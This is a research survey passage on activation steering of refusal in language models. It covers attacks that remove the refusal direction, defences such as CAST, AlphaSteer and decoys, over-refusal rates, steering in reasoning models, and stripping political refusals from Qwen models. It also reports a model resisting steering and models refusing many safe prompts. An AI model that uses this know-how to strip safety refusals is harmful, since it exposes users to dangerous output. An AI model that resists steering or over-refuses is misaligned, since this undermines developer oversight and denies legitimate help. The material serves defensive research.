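No published study seems to have clamped an SAE feature or used a condition rule in a model trained on extended refusals, varied openings or one of the late-2026 defences. Clamping amounts to adding a feature's direction, so the argument for addition should also apply to clamping if the feature still represents refusal. A developer would have to check that first, and may have to train the SAE further.

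Condition rules depend instead on the model's ability to separate categories of prompt. Extended-refusal training left a sizeable distance between harmful and harmless prompts, so refitting a CAST condition on such a model seems feasible. INSEP is a harder case because it trains away this separation along one direction. A stored condition for "harmful" that relies on that direction would probably fail, while a condition for legal questions might be unaffected.

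Truong ran CAST and AlphaSteer, but as rival defences on ordinary models. Without steering, removing the refusal direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's refusal score, which is higher when the model is more inclined to refuse, from 7.1 to −16.0. After the same removal, the score was −12.4 with CAST and 0.9 with AlphaSteer. AlphaSteer therefore restored much of Gemma's lost refusal, but the model's maths score dropped from 56.2% to 16.8%. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaSteer made no difference to the refusal score after removal. CAST's settings were evidently bad for Llama, where maths accuracy fell from 70.2% to 3.2%, so its refusal result there means little.

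### Steering away from refusal

Among legitimate uses of steering, these defences are most likely to hinder reducing over-refusal, because it resembles what they are meant to prevent. If removing the main refusal direction barely lowers an extended-refusal model's refusal rate, subtracting a multiple of that direction may not do much to reduce refusals of harmless prompts either.

Some hardened models refuse so many safe prompts that they need such a correction. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, the original Llama 3 8B answered 94.8% of safe XSTest prompts. A version trained with latent adversarial training answered 20.8%, and one trained to refuse with its refusal direction suppressed answered 60.4%. Models with four other trained defences answered more than 95%, so hardening a model needn't make it refuse more safe prompts.

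The decoy method shows that a model can be corrected for over-refusal and still resist attacks that remove refusal. Muhamed and colleagues estimated a separate over-refusal direction from harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused, and removed it from the weights. The share of safe XSTest prompts answered rose from 91.6% to 99.2%, while the average success rate of standard removal attacks fell from 1.8% to 1.0%. This is possible if wrongly refusing a harmless prompt and refusing a harmful one depend on different directions, as the low cosines in Joad and colleagues' comparison suggest. However, the decoy method hides the original refusal mechanism rather than spreading it over many directions, so the same correction might fail in an extended-refusal model.

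*Beyond Shallow Alignment* argues that three desirable properties conflict: refusal does not depend on a few components, steering it does not harm other abilities, and small local edits can correct it. None of the study's nine models had all three. But steering a single head is a very local edit, and although it failed in Gemma after ORPO, steering whole layers worked. Refusal spread over many components can still lie along one direction if they all write to that direction.

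### Who can still steer

It is hard to build a defence that blocks an attacker's steering vector but not the developer's. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes authorized steerability, which builders need, from unauthorized steerability, which attackers exploit. According to the paper, the only widely used way to keep authorized steerability while limiting the unauthorized kind is not to release the weights. A developer who hosts a model and keeps its weights private can therefore leave the refusal direction easy to find, and use it for steering, at little extra risk.

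A decoy might give the maker of a released model an advantage, because the maker measures the real refusal direction before hiding it and could keep that vector for steering. With extended-refusal training, the maker has to search the finished model for usable directions like everyone else.

Models may also resist steering without being trained to. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used SAE features to steer models off topic. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped, remarked that its reply was wrong and returned to the question while the steering continued. This happened in 3.8% of cases, and less often in smaller models. The researchers warn that such resistance could interfere with beneficial steering. They didn't test steering towards refusal. If a model recovered in a similar way there, it would start to decline and then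 answer anyway.

Developers should also weigh the protection they gain against the added difficulty of steering. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned seven defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful data for 100 steps, and all seven ended within 0.07 of the undefended model on the harm scale. The comparison did not include extended-refusal models.

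## Steering refusal in models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer and read it as they write the answer. Later tokens can therefore pick up a decision to refuse from the activations on the prompt and also from the chain of thought, which might include a sentence like "I should decline this". That sentence stays in the context even if someone later switches steering off.

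Suppose a toy model adds up the influences on its answer and refuses if the total is above 0. A request counts for −1, reasoning that plans an answer for −3, reasoning that argues for refusing for +3, and steering towards refusal for +2.

| Steering | Reasoning | Total | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | plans an answer | −4 | answers |
| only during the answer | plans an answer | −2 | answers |
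| during the answer | none | 1 | refuses |
| from the start | argues for declining | 4 | refuses |
| none | argues for declining, copied from the steered run | 2 | refuses |

The same vector fails or works depending on what the model has already written.

### Separating the text from the activations

*Beyond a Single Direction* made this comparison in a real model, but steered away from refusal. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1. The researchers took 100 harmful instructions that the model refuses, steered it with a difference in means, and counted the remaining refusals.

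| Steering | Chain of thought | Refusals that remained |
|---|---|---|
| none | original | 100% |
| yes | original | 57% or 61% |
| yes | none | 30% |
| yes | rewritten under steering | 6% |
| none | rewritten under steering | 52% |

(The two figures in the second row are for vectors measured at the end of the reasoning and at the end of the instruction.)

The original reasoning, which had led to a refusal, partly counteracted the steering. The last row is the clearest evidence that the text has its own effect, because this run shared only the text with the steered run, and about half of the outcomes still changed.

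The 30% is harder to interpret because the study doesn't report what the model does with neither reasoning nor steering, so some of those refusals might have disappeared anyway. The percentages are also the best results over many layers, measured on the same 100 prompts, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 sampled replies. The 4-point gap in the second row is too small to interpret, but the larger gaps are probably real, at least for this one model.

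Reasoning doesn't always make refusal more likely. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's activations. In several weakly aligned reasoning models, including this one, the predicted probability of refusing stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped at the tokens that end it. Cutting the reasoning short increased refusals in the models where they tried it. This seems to conflict with the result above because *Beyond a Single Direction* used only instructions that the model refuses, so the model's reasoning already favoured refusal. Reasoning probably strengthens whichever decision it supports.

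### A chat model's vector in a reasoning model

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal vectors from ordinary chat models still work in reasoning models from the same pretrained families. They added vectors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to DeepSeek's two distilled models of about the same size. Unsafe replies on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 45% to 21% in the Llama-based model and from 59% to 27% in the Qwen-based one.

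The old vectors therefore kept at least part of their effect. We can't tell how much, because the researchers didn't compare them with vectors computed on the reasoning models or check whether the models also refused more harmless prompts. The 45% is hard to reconcile with *Beyond a Single Direction*, where the same model refused 100 instructions from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful prompts. The two studies may have used different sampling settings or judges that differed in strictness.

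In a second test, Yang and colleagues added the vector only at the first token of the reasoning. They also tried writing the word "Safety" there instead. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies on StrongReject, another set of harmful requests.

| Start of the reasoning | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 37.4 | 49.2 |
| refusal vector added | 7.4 | 15.0 |
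| "Safety" written | 4.5 | 20.1 |

One written word had about as much effect as the vector. Using the vector on the reasoning model also required training a small network to set its strength.

Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to a sharp drop in the refusal signal at the first generated token, whereas Yin and colleagues found a drop at the end of the reasoning. Part of the drop at the first token may just reflect the choice of opening word. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from the parts of the chat model that decide between starting with "Sure" and starting with "I", but the reasoning models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. In the Llama-based model, the signal also drops on harmless prompts.

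A text phrase is easier to reuse across models than a steering vector. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had a separate safety model check each reasoning step and insert "Wait, think safely" when a step looked unsafe. The same phrase worked in six models that take images as well as text. In one of them, LlamaV-o1, the jailbreak success rate fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. The phrase "Wait, think again" did little, so the mention of safety matters. However, the researchers chose the phrase using samples from the same four benchmarks they tested on.

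### Refusal Steering on political topics

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) tries to stop a reasoning model from avoiding political questions while keeping its refusals of harmful requests. The main model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, refused 92.4% of 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics.

These refusals are hard to count because the model often gives an official-sounding statement instead of declining. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), an audit of political refusals, found that Chinese models deflected without openly refusing in 23% of their Chinese-language political answers, compared with 2% of their English ones. Earlier, in *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) identified refusals by looking for stock phrases or an empty reasoning section. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that such patterns didn't work for their models, so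 they used another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as a judge.

The judge labels each of five replies to a prompt as a refusal (z = 1) or an answer (z = −1), without seeing the reasoning. The prompt's refusal score is

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅z₅,

where the weights w add up to 1 and are larger for replies that the model considers more probable. With three replies weighted 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18, of which the first two are refusals, the score is 0.64. The paper says that the model produced its replies by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If so, all five replies would be the same, and the score would only average five verdicts on one reply.

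### The ridge-regularised vector

The difference in means can point partly along directions in which ordinary prompts vary a lot for unrelated reasons. García-Ferrero and colleagues correct for this with

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (mean refused − mean answered),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on answered prompts, which records how much they vary in each direction. The small number λ keeps the result stable where they hardly vary at all. Suppose the difference in means is (4, 3), and the answered prompts have a variance of 4 in the first number and 0.5 in the second. If we ignore λ, the corrected vector points along (1, 6). Its cosine similarity with the original is 0.72.

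*AlphaSteer* also uses activations on harmless prompts, but to decide how hard to push. Here they change the direction of the push.

Another variant gives more weight to prompts with clear refusal scores and measures activations relative to the average for prompts with scores near zero. The vectors come from the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, but the software adds them at every token the model generates, including its reasoning.

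An automatic search chooses how many layers to steer and how strongly. It first finds settings that reduce refusals by a target amount on held-out political prompts, then picks the one that least changes the probability of the model's normal answers in 128 other conversations. The search also tested replacing an activation's position along the vector, much as clamping does, but it selected adding the vector every time.

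### Which variants worked

García-Ferrero and colleagues computed each vector from two datasets. The smaller contrasts 579 sensitive prompts with 562 ordinary ones about China. The larger has 1,497 sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including maths, code and everyday conversation. All figures are percentages.

| Data and vector | Political prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Engineering exam score |
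|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92.4 | 99.0 | 76.9 |
| Small, difference in means | 33.2 | 81.0 | 72.6 |
| Small, ridge | 27.1 | 82.0 | 71.5 |
| Small, weighted | 55.0 | 91.0 | 74.9 |
| Small, weighted ridge | 47.4 | 90.0 | 73.4 |
| Large, difference in means | 58.8 | 92.0 | 74.7 |
| Large, ridge | 67.1 | 86.9 | 70.8 |
| Large, weighted | 33.7 | 84.0 | 71.4 |
| Large, weighted ridge | 23.8 | 99.0 | 67.7 |

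Only the last vector met both goals. It went past the researchers' target of 30% to 40%, which they had set because some of the political prompts might call for insurrection. The school maths score fell only slightly (96.7% to 96.1%), but the engineering score fell by nine points, the largest drop in the table. In *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025), Multiverse Computing promises that an edited version of the model behaves identically on uncensored prompts. If the company used this vector for the edit, I doubt that this is true for engineering questions.

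The ridge correction alone performed worst on the larger dataset, so it isn't a general improvement. García-Ferrero and colleagues attribute the weighted variants' success there to the neutral point. But in their formula for the weighted ridge vector, the neutral point cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, so it can affect the result only through the covariance. It seems at least as likely that the difference comes from the weights, or from luck in comparing eight vectors on the same test prompts.

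Reversing the same vector's sign makes the model refuse more. This raised refusals on world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. Trying to reach 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too. The researchers suggest adding a condition like CAST's when using the vector to increase refusals.

### The 80B model and the 4B models

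García-Ferrero and colleagues repeated the weighted ridge method on two models with 4 billion parameters, one that reasons and one that doesn't.

| Model | Political prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.4 → 23.8 | 99 → 99 |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.5 → 34.7 | 98 → 78 |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89.1 → 32.7 | 99 → 55 |

Both small models kept their scores on the general benchmarks but lost many of their safety refusals. The researchers suggest that the large model represents political and safety refusals separately, while small ones merge them. This is plausible, but size alone can't explain the result, since most of the other vectors also weakened safety refusals in the 80B model, by up to 18 points. The researchers tried only one kind of vector on the small models, and a different one might have worked better.

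Among the small models, the one that reasons kept more of its safety refusals. Its reasoning may have restored some of them, but the search also produced different settings for the two models.

The refusal scores depend on the model's own replies, so García-Ferrero and colleagues had to recompute the scores, then the vectors, and then the settings for each model. They kept the judge, the prompts and the search procedure the same. The search picked 16 layers for the 80B model but only two and four for the small ones, and the steering strengths differed by a factor of up to 13. Nobody tried the vector from one 4B model on the other, which would have been an easy way to test whether vectors can be reused.

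### Whether the two studies conflict

*Beyond a Single Direction* concludes that one direction can't fully control refusal in a reasoning model, while *Refusal Steering* controls political refusals with one vector per layer. These results conflict less than they seem to. In *Refusal Steering*, the model always wrote its reasoning under steering, and steering also worked almost every time in *Beyond a Single Direction* when the model did this. Steering was weak mainly when the researchers kept reasoning that the model had written without steering. That would happen in a product only if the developer switched steering on after the model had finished thinking.

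The studies also differ too much for a close comparison. One used harmful requests and an 8B model that learned to reason by imitation. The other used political questions and an 80B model, and political refusals may be easier to remove than safety refusals. Both measured the vector at the end of the prompt, though *Beyond a Single Direction* also tried the end of the reasoning, so the measurement position matters less. Settling the question would require running the 80B model with its original reasoning kept in place.

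García-Ferrero and colleagues present one result as a challenge to the idea of a single refusal direction, but it doesn't count against that idea. The ten largest entries of their vector make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude, so they describe refusal as spread over many dimensions. But a single direction can have thousands of non-zero entries.

### Adding refusal to reasoning models

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, combined a text reminder with activation steering. They added a reminder to be responsible before and after each request, measured how the reminder shifted the model's activations on harmful prompts, and added that shift again as a steering vector. They also tested AlphaSteer for comparison. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded, then the percentage of maths problems solved.

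| Model, with reasoning on | No defence | AlphaSteer | Reminder | Reminder and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8 / 89.6 | 39.5 / 73.4 | 12.0 / 89.8 | 4.8 / 90.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.5 / 92.2 | 36.3 / 65.8 | 10.5 / 91.0 | 5.0 / 90.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.0 / 92.8 | 30.8 / 73.4 | 6.8 / 94.2 | 3.0 / 92.8 |

The reminder accounted for most of the drop in harmful compliance, and adding the vector roughly halved what remained. In one example, a user asks for a blog post that recommends an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia. With the reminder alone, the model writes in its reasoning that it shouldn't spread misleading information, but still produces the post. With both the reminder and the vector, it refuses.

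AlphaSteer barely reduced harmful replies and lowered maths scores by 16 to 26 points. As on MMLU, its steering probably affected text unlike the prompts used to fit it, and a long chain of thought gives it thousands of tokens to disturb. Zheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned AlphaSteer carelessly, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. They report that the layers and strengths used in their own method don't carry over readily between models, or even between model sizes.

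Counting refusals misses cases where a model writes harmful details in its reasoning and then refuses in its answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore judged both the reasoning and the answer. They computed one vector for each of 20 safety principles and added only those for which the prompt's activation was closer to unsafe examples than to safe ones. On 2,000 held-out prompts, the number of unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 360 to 203, and unsafe reasoning fell about as much. In MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, unsafe reasoning fell from 237 cases to 54 but unsafe answers only from 212 to 161, so safer reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

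Li and colleagues got their best results by steering once, as the model read the prompt. Steering repeatedly while the model wrote made a 1.5B model less safe and sometimes made the 7B model write nonsense. Adding all 20 vectors to every prompt also worked much worse than choosing among them. These comparisons probably used about 20 prompts per model, since every reported rate is a multiple of 5%.

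Reasoning may also reduce the side effects of steering. *TrustMI* (2026) steers Qwen3.5 9B along a direction for trust in the user, but leaves the reasoning tokens unsteered. The steering still changed how often the model refused harmful tasks. Reducing trust lowered the model's score on harmless tasks by 14.6 points with reasoning off and by 5.0 points with it on.
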